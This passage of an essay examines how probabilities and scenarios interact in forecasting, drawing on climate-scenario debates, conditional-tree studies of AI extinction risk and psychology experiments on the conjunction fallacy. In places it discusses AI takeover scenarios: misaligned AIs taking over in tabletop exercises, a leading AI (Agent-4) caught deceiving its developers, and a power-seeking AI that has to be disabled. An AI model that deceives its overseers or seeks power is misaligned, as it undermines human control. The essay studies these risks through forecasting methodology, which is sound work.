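In the same interview, Kokotajlo comes close to giving odds for two branches. He thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on humanity under present conditions. If that means at least a 50% chance of catastrophe without Plan A, against 15% with it, the plan lowers the risk by at least 35 percentage points. Raising the chance of adoption from 5% to 20% would then reduce the overall risk by at least 0.15 × 35, or about five points. But losing control of AI isn't quite the same as total catastrophe, and people in a world that adopted Plan A would probably be more alert to the danger anyway.

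His team's tabletop exercises offer a rough way to avoid the second problem. The team has run about 100, and about ten began with the United States and China already informally agreed on something like Plan A. The organisers imposed the agreement, so these games are closer to Pearl's "do" than to a forecast about worlds that reach an agreement by themselves. Kokotajlo says they went much better on average than the others. In roughly two of them, however, governments restricted computing power, a later administration removed the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. Ten games are enough to reveal a weakness like that, but far too few to support a figure of 15%.

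Kokotajlo thinks that if Plan A fails, the most likely cause is regulators approving a dangerous AI by mistake, and the second most likely is the deal collapsing. He doesn't give separate odds for either. The foreword to *AI 2040* by AI Futures Project also sets out four alternative plans without giving the likelihood of each.

### The dispute in climate science

Climate researchers have argued for a quarter of a century about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions. The scenarios belonged to four families, each with its own story about population, wealth and technology, and the panel assigned no probabilities to any of the scenarios or families. The following year it used the scenarios to project that the world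 would warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

In *What Is "Dangerous" Climate Change?* (2001), the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected to presenting the scenarios without probabilities. Anyone preparing for climate change needs to know whether warming near the top of the projected range is a serious prospect or a remote one. Schneider argued that if the people who wrote the scenarios didn't estimate their probabilities, people who knew less would guess. One obvious guess is that every scenario is equally likely. Wigley and Raper made that assumption the same year in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* and found a 90% chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9°C.

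Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied to Schneider in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate* (2001). They argued that natural scientists can base probabilities on repeated measurements, but that nobody can do this for human societies, whose development depends on choices people haven't made yet. They worried that experts' odds would be falsely precise and hide this uncertainty.

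The argument about repeated measurements rules out too much. Each election happens only once and depends on people's choices, but forecasters can still give useful odds. The argument about choice is stronger, though whether it holds depends on who is using the scenario. A government deciding whether to cut emissions needs to know what would follow from each decision, not how likely it is to make the cuts. An engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall can't choose the world's emissions, so she needs to know how likely each level is.

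The same is true of the October vote. Committee members need the 0.4 and the 0.1, preferably in their causal versions. The 30% chance of a slowdown doesn't help them, because it is a forecast of what they will do. A small country that has no vote but wants to prepare needs all three numbers.

Morgan and Keith (2008), in *Improving the Way We Think About Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide*, objected to the storylines themselves. They argued that detailed stories make people overconfident and that researchers should instead estimate probabilities for ranges of a quantity. A forecaster could, for example, give a 20% chance that emissions in 2050 will fall within a certain range. This solves the problem of defining a class for anything with a natural scale, such as emissions or the date of AGI, but it helps less with the committee's vote or an AI's goals.

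The history of the RCP8.5 pathway supports Schneider's worry. Its developers designed it as a high-emissions future without climate policy, and named it for the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre it would produce in 2100. Many later studies called it "business as usual", as if it were the expected result of no new policy. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the "Business as Usual" Story Is Misleading*, pointed out that it required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. The pathway led to nearly 5°C of warming, while policies already in place were expected to lead to about 3°C. They asked researchers to label it as an unlikely worst case.

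Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the pathway in *RCP8.5 Tracks Cumulative CO2 Emissions*. They showed that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of it, and argued that it was still useful for studying the period up to 2050. That doesn't justify the label, because a pathway can match actual emissions for 15 years and still depend on an implausible amount of coal later.

Published odds wouldn't necessarily have prevented the mistake. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, combined experts' growth forecasts with a climate model and found a greater than 35% chance that carbon dioxide concentrations would exceed those in RCP8.5. Two years later, Hausfather and Peters called that level of emissions highly unlikely. But a figure of 35% is easier to dispute than the phrase "business as usual", which people can repeat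 for years without noticing that it is a forecast.

Writers of AI scenarios use similar labels. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the D in Plan D, in which companies race at full speed, stands for "do nothing" or "default". On the day *AI 2040* came out, Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted his co-author Thomas Larsen as saying the world was "on track for this really scary status quo". They think that future is likely, so they aren't repeating the mistake people made with RCP8.5. But a reader can't tell from the word "default" whether they think its probability is 40% or 90%.

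Climate researchers have since moved some way towards Schneider's view. The IPCC's 2021 report said that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 had become unlikely, though it still gave no numerical odds for its main scenarios. The team designing scenarios for the next generation of climate models, led by Detlef van Vuuren, judged emissions that high implausible and set the top of its range lower.

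Other researchers now forecast the policies as well. Rennert and colleagues (2021), in *The Social Cost of Carbon*, asked ten experts for two sets of emissions forecasts, one allowing for the policy changes they expected and one assuming that current policies stayed in place. Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of Emissions Pathways in the Coupled Climate–Social System*, built a model in which public opinion, politics and technology affect one another, and ran it 100,000 times. Both studies assign probabilities to future choices. Grübler and Nakicenovic thought nobody could do this responsibly, and the accuracy of the forecasts will help show whether they were right.

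### Choosing forks by how much they would change a forecast

Numbers can also help writers decide where to put a fork. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to do this at the Forecasting Research Institute. Each fork in a conditional tree is an event that would change someone's forecast of a final outcome. Their outcome was human extinction from AI, defined as AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

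The team spent about an hour interviewing each of 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Each person named events that were reasonably likely and would substantially change their forecast of extinction. The team turned their answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the team used these quick judgements, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a shorter list for careful forecasting.

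The team then scored each question by its value of information, which is how much they expected the answer to change a person's forecast. A question scores low if it concerns an event that would greatly change the forecast but almost certainly won't happen, or a likely event that would barely change it.

One of the highest-scoring events was AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of ordinary life by 2030. Examples include freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or stopping at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. On average, the experts gave extinction a 17% chance, and they thought this event would make it 1.9 times as likely, or about 32%.

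If the event doesn't happen, the forecast has to fall, because the two conditional forecasts must average out to 17% when weighted by the chance of each answer. Suppose the event has a 20% chance (an invented figure). The chance of extinction without it is then

(0.17 − 0.2 × 0.32) / 0.8 ≈ 0.13.

An expert's estimate of the risk of extinction would therefore have a 20% chance of rising by 15 points and an 80% chance of falling by about four, so it would move by about six points on average. Learning the answer would remove about 4% of the expert's uncertainty about extinction, as measured by entropy.

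The team compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular AI questions from forecasting sites. The superforecasters' judgements made nine of the 13 more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). For questions due between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Answering even the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding badly, would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question.

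The comparison probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The eight superforecasters who judged the final questions had also helped to select them, while the team chose the popular questions mainly by how many people had answered them. The rankings of individual questions are even less reliable. Only four to six experts answered each one, and the high score for the event about ordinary life depended heavily on one person's strong opinion. A question about AIs buying things for themselves, which the team had picked at random from the bottom half of the first round, came second among the experts' questions for 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public forecasting series, lets anyone forecast extinction with and without each of four leading events, which should eventually provide a larger sample.

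The most awkward result for a scenario about a race is that a question about an AI arms race with several leading powers scored poorly. On average, it left the superforecasters' forecasts unchanged and raised the experts' by a factor of only 1.1. The question was about whether there would be a race, not whether the leader would slow down after catching its AI in a deception, so it doesn't test the October vote. An average factor close to 1 can also hide people whose forecasts would move in opposite directions. Still, the result suggests that writers should check whether a fork would change anyone's forecast before building two endings on it.

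In another of the study's events, which is much closer to *AI 2027*, developers find an AI seeking power and have to try to disable or destroy it, at a cost of more than $5 million. A discovery like this saves humanity in the slowdown ending, but in the study it multiplied the forecast of extinction by 1.4 for experts and 2.4 for superforecasters.

Finding a power-seeking AI is evidence that AIs seek power, which is a reason to expect more danger, but it may also cause people to act, which would reduce the danger. When the Forecasting Research Institute published its results online, a reader asked why experts associated a warning with more danger instead of expecting it to frighten people into taking more care. The researchers replied that the sample was tiny and that the type of warning might matter. In a related study with many of the same experts, warnings that involved large numbers of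 deaths or great damage lowered the forecast of extinction, mostly because forecasters expected society to respond.

McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the links in their trees to be causal or ask the experts whether they were. Their method is therefore better for finding events to watch for than decisions to change. To choose a fork like the October vote, a writer would need to ask forecasters a different question, such as how much the risk would fall if somebody forced the committee to slow down without changing anything earlier.

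## How one detailed story changes the probability people give it

People assign the probabilities on an event tree by judgement, and a story about one branch can change the probability they give it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

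Some participants estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. All of them chose from nine answers, ranging from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

By the conjunction rule, a suspension must be at least as probable as an invasion and a suspension together. Yet the average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% with the invasion added. Two other pairs of events gave similar results. (The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

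| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who judged | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet suspension of relations | Invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 245 students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the effect was smaller for oil because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of a price rise. If so, a story raises people's estimates most when it supplies a cause they wouldn't have thought of.

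The two groups of forecasters differed more about the chance of a suspension than their raw estimates show. If a suspension had a 50% chance of coming with an invasion, an estimate of 0.47% for the two events together implies 0.94% for a suspension, nearly seven times the other group's figure.

No individual forecaster broke the conjunction rule, since each saw only one version. Perhaps the mention of Poland, which was under martial law at the time, reminded people of a real danger and they sensibly raised their estimates. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. If the reminder explains the difference, the people who saw only the outcome had overlooked one of the main ways it could happen. A story can therefore correct an underestimate as well as create an overestimate.

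### How a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. Suppose an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a suspension of diplomatic relations 40% of the time, so the chance of both is 0.4%. People think of the 40% first, which raises their estimate for both, even if they know they have to allow for the chance of an invasion.

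Researchers tested how much the causal link matters by asking 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey. The students chose whether he was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second answer can't be right, but 58% chose it. Another 90 students got a version in which the person over 55 was a second, unrelated man, and only 29% made the mistake. Each event was as likely as before, so the link between age and heart attacks must explain much of the difference.

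Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. In another experiment, 171 students read about a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling, then ranked several possible police findings about him by probability. Half the students saw the statement that he had killed an employee, and 23% of them ranked it above drug addiction. The other half saw that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", and 50% of them ranked that above drug addiction. Specifying the motive can only lower the probability, because it rules out killings for revenge or in self-defence.

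Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive raises estimates of an act's probability when the motive explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and doesn't come to mind unprompted. A well-written scenario supplies causes like this at almost every step. A reader of *AI 2027* may readily believe that the committee would keep using Agent-4 with a Chinese rival two months behind. That is a judgement about the vote given the rival, the theft and everything else in the story, but the reader can easily become just as confident in the whole sequence.

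### Imagining an outcome

Imagining a result can also change a person's own forecast. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did.

In a second experiment, 93 students imagined, in general terms, either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had recently been champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season match, but the two groups predicted similar win–loss records.

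Some of Carroll's students also explained the result they had imagined, and this made no further difference. Carroll concluded that imagining an event makes it easier to bring to mind, and that people use this ease to judge how likely the event is. Psychologists call this way of judging the availability heuristic.

In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter had people imagine winning a contest or being arrested, and each group came to think that the event was more likely to happen to them. Imagining also affected behaviour. Homeowners who were asked to imagine enjoying cable television were later more likely than others to subscribe when they had the chance. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) describes the study.

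The cable result isn't clearly a mistake about probability. Homeowners decide for themselves whether to subscribe, and thinking about the benefits may have made them want the service. Picturing an arrest or an election victory can't make it more likely as directly.

Sherman and colleagues predicted that an event would seem less likely if people found it hard to imagine. They found that imagining a disease made it seem more likely when its symptoms were easy to picture, such as aching muscles, and less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

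Koehler's 1991 review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, proposed a different mechanism. To explain or imagine something, people temporarily assume it is true and see how well it fits what they know. This changes how they see the problem, how they weigh evidence and what information they look for, so they become more confident in that possibility and less confident in others.

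For example, an islander who assumes that the ferry will still be running in 2035 might see the council's debts as a reason it won't build a bridge, then look for news about cheap electric ferries. The same debts could also stop the council from replacing the ferry, but the islander is less likely to think of this after assuming that the ferry survives.

Koehler argued that treating a possibility as true is enough to increase confidence in it. This explains why adding an explanation did not raise confidence further among Carroll's students, who had already treated the result as true. It fits the disease study less well, because symptoms that were hard to imagine lowered confidence. Both effects may occur, with a difficult or unconvincing story cancelling the gain from assuming that it is true.

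Tešić and Hahn note that people are more likely to believe simple explanations. *AI 2027* has hundreds of steps, but many readers will remember a very simple explanation of why its endings differ, which is that two votes changed.

These effects should be strongest for the people who write scenarios, because they have to imagine and explain the events repeatedly. In *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, a 2015 brain-imaging study, 22 people rated future events they had imagined often as more plausible than those they had imagined less often (2.93 against 2.60 on average). The *AI 2027* team scrapped and rewrote its story many times, so it had much more practice than the people in the study.

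Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts don't show a simple effect, though. Before publication, Lifland's median date for AGI moved towards the story's 2027 while Kokotajlo's moved away from it, and a separate forecasting model influenced both. The disease study may be more relevant to the endings the team abandoned. The team couldn't write a convincing long pause that began in October 2027, and that difficulty may have made such a pause seem less likely than it was.

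### Absorption in a story

A third explanation is that someone absorbed in a story has less attention to spare for objections. In 2000, the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock called this absorption "transportation". They had people read about a murder in a shopping mall, and the most absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those the story implied. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

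This evidence is weaker than Carroll's because absorption wasn't randomly assigned. People who already see the world as dangerous may find a story about a murder more absorbing. In a scenario, a footnote about chip production gives readers a chance to stop and doubt the plot, but only if they look at the footnote.

A recent experiment used random assignment to separate the effect of a story from the effect of its details. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) told people about thefts in a small town and repeatedly asked them for the probability that one of two suspects was guilty, paying them for accuracy. Some clues pointed to one suspect. Others gave details of the investigation that were equally likely whoever was guilty. Participants knew these probabilities, so the second kind of clue should not change their estimates.

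A second group read the same story with each irrelevant clue replaced by a message saying there was no new information. A third group faced the same problem with coloured balls from two urns, with white balls as the irrelevant evidence.

| After an uninformative signal | Story with irrelevant clues | Coloured balls | Story with "no information" messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people changed their estimate | 76.3% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
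| Average change, in percentage points | 14.2 | 10.3 | 5.1 |
| Participants whose answers best fitted a habit of resetting to 50% | 36.7% | 21.6% | 8.9% |

Many people who read the irrelevant clues went back to exactly 50%, even when earlier clues had pointed strongly to one suspect. In simulations by Albertazzi and colleagues, this habit made beliefs less accurate, and people needed much more information to reach a firm conclusion.

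So a detail can distort judgement without making the event it describes seem likelier. The comparison between the two stories also suggests that irrelevant details caused most of the distortion, and the story form caused little by itself. *AI 2027* gives readers many details of uncertain relevance, such as approval ratings and the number of copies of each AI, but no table of probabilities to show which ones matter. The future also has more than two possibilities, so it is unclear what a reader who discards earlier evidence would go back to.

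### Whether people misread the question

Some psychologists think many of these mistakes are misunderstandings, because "probable" can mean something close to "plausible" in everyday speech, and a detailed story may well be more plausible than a bare claim. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* (2026) distinguishes the two. It defines plausibility partly by how easily people can imagine a future and organise it as a story, so a future can be highly plausible and still improbable. The paper argues that plausibility in this sense helps to explain why people act on some climate projections and ignore others.

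Much of the argument has been about Linda, a fictional 31-year-old woman who is single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about social justice as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students about her, and 85% said she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. When they asked 60 others which statement they would bet on to win $10, the figure fell to 56%, so thinking about what would win the bet evidently helped some people.

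One experiment avoided the word "probable" by asking students to bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. They could choose one of three sequences to appear somewhere in 20 rolls. One was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the beginning. The shorter sequence was the better bet because it appears whenever the longer one does and can also appear without it. With $25 at stake, 65% of 125 students still chose the longer one, apparently because its share of greens was closer to the die's.

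The Istanbul forecasters also gave their answers as percentages, and it's hard to see how somebody could use 0.5% to rate how good a story is. Misreading "probable" can therefore explain some of the errors with Linda, but not the results most relevant to scenarios.

Another objection is that people misread the second statement as a conditional probability. Tversky and Kahneman checked this with the health survey. They asked 147 students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage had both had one and were over 55. 65% made the mistake of giving a higher answer to the second question, and their average answer to it was 45%. When another group estimated the percentage of men over 55 who had had a heart attack, the average was 59%. The students who made the mistake were therefore not simply estimating the conditional probability, although it may have influenced them.

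Students made the mistake much less often when they were asked for numbers of people instead of percentages, because it is then easy to see that one group is part of the other. When the question asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% of students made the mistake. The rate fell to 11% when they also had to say how many of the 100 were over 55.

### Two opponents run the experiment together

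Asking people for a count instead of a probability reduces the error much less when each person sees only one of the descriptions. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1996 that, when asked about women like Linda, one group gave a higher average count for "bank tellers and active feminists" than another group gave for bank tellers. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" caused this result. An invitation to "friends and colleagues" goes to people who are either, so some participants may have counted every bank teller and every feminist.

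Hertwig repeated the experiment in Munich with 30 students per group. One group estimated that 132 out of 1,000 women like Linda worked as bank tellers. A second group, asked about "bank tellers and active feminists", gave a figure of 337. A third group gave only 125 when the question made it clear that each woman counted had to be both, so the clearer wording removed the effect.

Kahneman and Hertwig then agreed to test their disagreement, with Barbara Mellers as the arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three experiments in which each person judged one of the competing descriptions. Hertwig proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and expected it to remove the effect, while Kahneman expected the effect to remain.

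The experiments differed in how many other questions participants answered about Linda. The table shows the average number of women out of 100 and the results of a later replication.

| Experiment | People per group | Bank tellers | With "and" | With "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One other question | About 108 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| No other questions | About 96 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Five other questions, with ranking first | About 40 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
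| 2021 replication, no other questions | About 257 | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's held in the second. Kahneman suggested that people think more analytically about a description when they see it on its own, while comparing it with others encourages them to judge by resemblance. The two psychologists still disagreed when they published.

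Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, registered their predictions in advance and repeated the test with 1,032 people online. They left out the other questions, as in the experiment that had favoured Hertwig, but found the effect with both "and" and "and are". The differences were about half a standard deviation and almost the same for the two phrases. This counts against Hertwig's explanation and against the idea that judging a description on its own protects people from the effect.

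The replication also had a result that was less favourable to Kahneman. Mellers and colleagues had also used a description of James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family. In 2021, people estimated that 18.4 of 100 men like him were Republicans, 15.2 were "Republicans and artists" and 15.6 were "Republicans and are artists". The estimate for Republicans was correctly the highest, although the differences weren't statistically significant. In the original experiments, the description of James had produced the effect in some versions but not in others.

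The effect is therefore real but depends on the description and on how researchers ask the question. Tversky and Kahneman said they had designed their problems to produce errors, so their percentages don't measure how often people make them in ordinary life.

### Stories and talks about AI

Short descriptions of the future sometimes have little effect on what people expect. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. Three groups read that human-level AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and that it could take over many kinds of work, including nursing and programming. The date they read made little difference to when most respondents expected automation to affect them. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* quotes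 Menon and Zhang calling these beliefs "stubborn".

This is evidence against the idea that any description of an event makes it seem more likely. But the texts differed mainly in a date and gave readers little to imagine or explain. Most people probably already had a view about their own job, while few of the Istanbul forecasters are likely to have thought much about the chance of a complete diplomatic break.

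A much larger shift followed a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of 89 people who filled in the same survey before and after the event. The median probability they gave to AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment, if nothing impeded its development, rose from the 40–60% range to 70%.

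The event offered arguments as well as vivid possibilities, and there was no comparison group, so the survey can't show what caused the change. People may also have answered differently because they knew what the organisers were interested in. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* points out that AI researchers gave a median of 5% in a 2023 survey with a similar but not identical question. The audience's answers before the talk were about 45 points higher than that, compared with a shift of about 20 points during the event, although the surveys were over two years apart. People who choose to hear about a catastrophe may already think it likely.

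Stories may also affect forecasts of events they don't describe. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a pilot study on the forum LessWrong, 42 people estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first read about an AI crisis and decided whether to authorise a military strike. This group tended to give higher estimates than the rest (p = .040 for the four questions combined). With so few people, the difference may well be due to chance. If the effect is real, a frightening story may remind readers why governments would want to avoid the events in it.

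Attention to one danger does not always come at the expense of others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people and found that the narratives did not distract them from immediate harms. But worry differs from judged probability, since someone can worry equally about two dangers while thinking one is much more likely.

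### When the reader or writer is a language model

Forecasters increasingly use language models, whose training data may include many discussions of the Linda problem. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a model called Jev both the original problem and an edited version, whose two answers were that a person has a particular job, or has that job and belongs to an activist group. It ran each version 500 times, reversing the order of the answers in half of the runs.

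Jev was right all 500 times on the original version and wrong all 500 times on the edited one. The average probability it gave the correct answer fell from about 90% to under 3%. A system that applied the conjunction rule would have answered both versions correctly, so Jev had probably learned the answer to a famous puzzle. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a related failure in OpenAI's older o1 model, which was given an altered Linda problem and solved the classic one instead.

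These results are for particular models, and newer ones may do better. But anyone who asks a model to rate a scenario should first test it on unfamiliar pairs of events, for example by asking for the probability of an outcome in one conversation and the probability of the same outcome together with a cause in another.

People have also tried to get forecasts from language models by having them write fiction. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) uses a prompt for a film script of under 150 words, set the day after an event might have happened. In the script, the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss whether the event occurred and reveal the probability it had in their models.

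To write the scene, the model has to pick an outcome before it gives a probability. Koehler would expect people who did this to become more confident in the outcome they picked. The prompt also describes the forecasters' models as "NEVER wrong", which could by itself make the model's answers more extreme. To isolate the effect of the story, a researcher would have to keep the other instructions the same and randomly decide whether the scene shows the event happening.

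### From one sentence to a long scenario

The Istanbul forecasters read a single added clause that contained no evidence, whereas *AI 2027* is much longer and comes with footnotes and research supplements. A reader who finishes it and raises her estimate of an AI takeover from 10% to 25% may have been swayed by a good story, or she may have learned something about computing power or AI deception. The older experiments can't show how much of such a change would be a mistake.

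The experiments also give little indication of how large the effect is. The clause about Poland more than tripled the average estimate but raised it by only a third of a percentage point. The same ratio would turn 20% into 67%, and there is no evidence in the data that a scenario could move a typical reader that far. Most of the experiments measured people's answers straight away, while someone who reads a scenario by choice may spend weeks discussing it with people who disagree.

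Footnotes could help if readers connect them to what they imagine. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes a 2021 study in which pairing facts with imagined consequences improved people's perception of pandemic risk. So imagination doesn't have to make judgement worse, but people in that study got the facts as part of the exercise, while readers of a scenario can skip the footnotes.

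Expertise doesn't reliably stop people from judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. When Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 physicians lists of possible symptoms, an average of 91% ranked a rare symptom combined with a common one as more likely than the rare symptom alone. Training in statistics helped when the comparison was obvious. Only 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken statistics courses made the same mistake in the Linda problem. The comparison is less obvious in a story, because a story shows only one way its outcome could come about.

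Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, partly because a plan that succeeds through a sequence of likely steps makes a better story than a plan that fails in one of many unlikely ways. The race and slowdown endings of *AI 2027* both follow one path to an outcome and leave out the many small failures that could have prevented that outcome, including failures in Agent-4's plans.

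The remedy from the health survey should also work for scenarios. A reader can picture 100 worlds like ours in April 2025 and ask in how many of them a leading company catches its best AI deceiving people by the end of 2027, how many of those worlds also have a close Chinese rival, and in how many of those the company carries on anyway. If her answers are 30, 15 and 10, she can see that she has given the sequence a 10% chance, however natural each step felt. To estimate the chance of the outcome, she would also need to count the worlds that reach it by another route.

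A direct experiment on scenario readers would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read either the research behind a scenario or the same research with the story, then ask everyone how likely the scenario's main events are. A third group could read the story without its invented details, much as Albertazzi and colleagues replaced irrelevant clues with messages that gave no information. Asking again a month later would show whether any difference lasts.

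## How seeing several futures changes judgement

If imagining one outcome makes it seem more likely, imagining a second should help offset that. The *AI 2027* team had a similar reason for writing two endings. In experiments, a second story can cancel the effect of the first, but several stories together can also make every outcome seem more likely than before, which can't be right when only one can happen.

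### A second explanation can undo the first

Early in the 1993 baseball season, Hirt and Markman (*Multiple Explanation*, 1995) gave 115 fans detailed reports on the seven teams in one division. Some fans imagined that the season was over and explained how the Montreal Expos had won. Others wrote the same explanation and then a second one, in which a different team won. All of them then estimated the Expos' chances of finishing first.

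| What the fans explained | Average chance given to the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a St. Louis Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Chicago Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team of their choice | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Florida Marlins win | 64% |

Explaining how the Expos could win raised the estimate of their chances by 23 points. Explaining how a serious rival could win as well removed most or all of that increase. Explaining a win by the Marlins, a new team that almost everyone expected to finish last, did almost nothing to reduce confidence in the Expos.

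The second explanation also made fans think about the Philadelphia Phillies, a team most had not explained. Fans who explained a plausible rival moved the Phillies from about third to about second in their predicted rankings. The Phillies were leading at the time and went on to win the division. Hirt and Markman concluded that people stop looking for alternatives once they have one good explanation, and that finding a second makes them start looking again.

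Their other two experiments suggest that the second explanation needn't be very different from the first. In one, 307 students read balanced evidence about two firefighters and judged whether taking risks goes with success in the job. On a 13-point scale, students who had explained why risk-taking would go with success averaged 10.1, those who had explained why it would go with failure averaged 5.9, and those who had explained nothing averaged 8.2. Every group that gave two explanations averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, even when one explanation was that risk-taking makes no difference.

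In the other experiment, 548 students read about a football match between two invented schools. Explaining both a narrow win and an easy win for the same team removed the bias about as well as explaining a win for each side. If this applies to long scenarios, two different race endings might protect readers from overconfidence about as well as a race ending and a slowdown ending.

But the participants wrote their own explanations, and reading someone else's may have less effect. "Removing the bias" also only means that people's estimates returned to the level of those who had explained nothing, which could be wrong too. The fans who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance but ranked the Phillies slightly higher. If they thought the Phillies had the same chance, they had only 8% left for the other five teams, four of which they considered real contenders.

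The Marlins result is the most relevant to *AI 2027*. Readers who find the slowdown ending believable may become less sure of the race ending and start thinking of other possibilities, but readers who think it depends on a series of very unlikely events may be as convinced by the race ending as if it had been the only one. Some readers will probably have the second reaction, since Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that the slowdown ending needs luck.

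### Wider ranges and safer choices

Scenario planners have often hoped that scenarios would cure overconfidence about quantities. When people give ranges they are 90% sure contain the true value, the ranges usually contain it much less than 90% of the time. In 1993, the decision researcher Schoemaker tested whether scenarios would widen such ranges. Business students picked strategic questions that mattered to them, such as a company's future market share or profit margin, and gave a best estimate and a 90% range. After working through scenarios, they answered again and gave wider ranges.

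Schoemaker suggested that scenarios work by using one bias to counteract another. A detailed story makes an extreme outcome seem more probable than it should, as in the conjunction fallacy, and this offsets people's habit of ignoring extremes. But the two errors need not be the same size, and someone whose range of expected outcomes was already wide enough would end up with one that was too wide.

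The method can also backfire. According to a note in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*, Schoemaker found that people who had to think of reasons for extreme outcomes sometimes narrowed their ranges because they didn't believe their own reasons. This resembles the Marlins case, where trying to explain an unlikely outcome left people as confident as before.

The study had no control group, as Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) point out in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. The students might have widened their ranges just because they answered the same question twice.

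People often choose differently depending on whether they are told that the same option has a 90% chance of success or a 10% chance of failure, an error known as framing bias. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports that scenario planning reduced this bias in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. It also improved the quality of their decisions more than traditional planning tools did. But according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated that quality themselves, so the result may show only that they felt better about their decisions.

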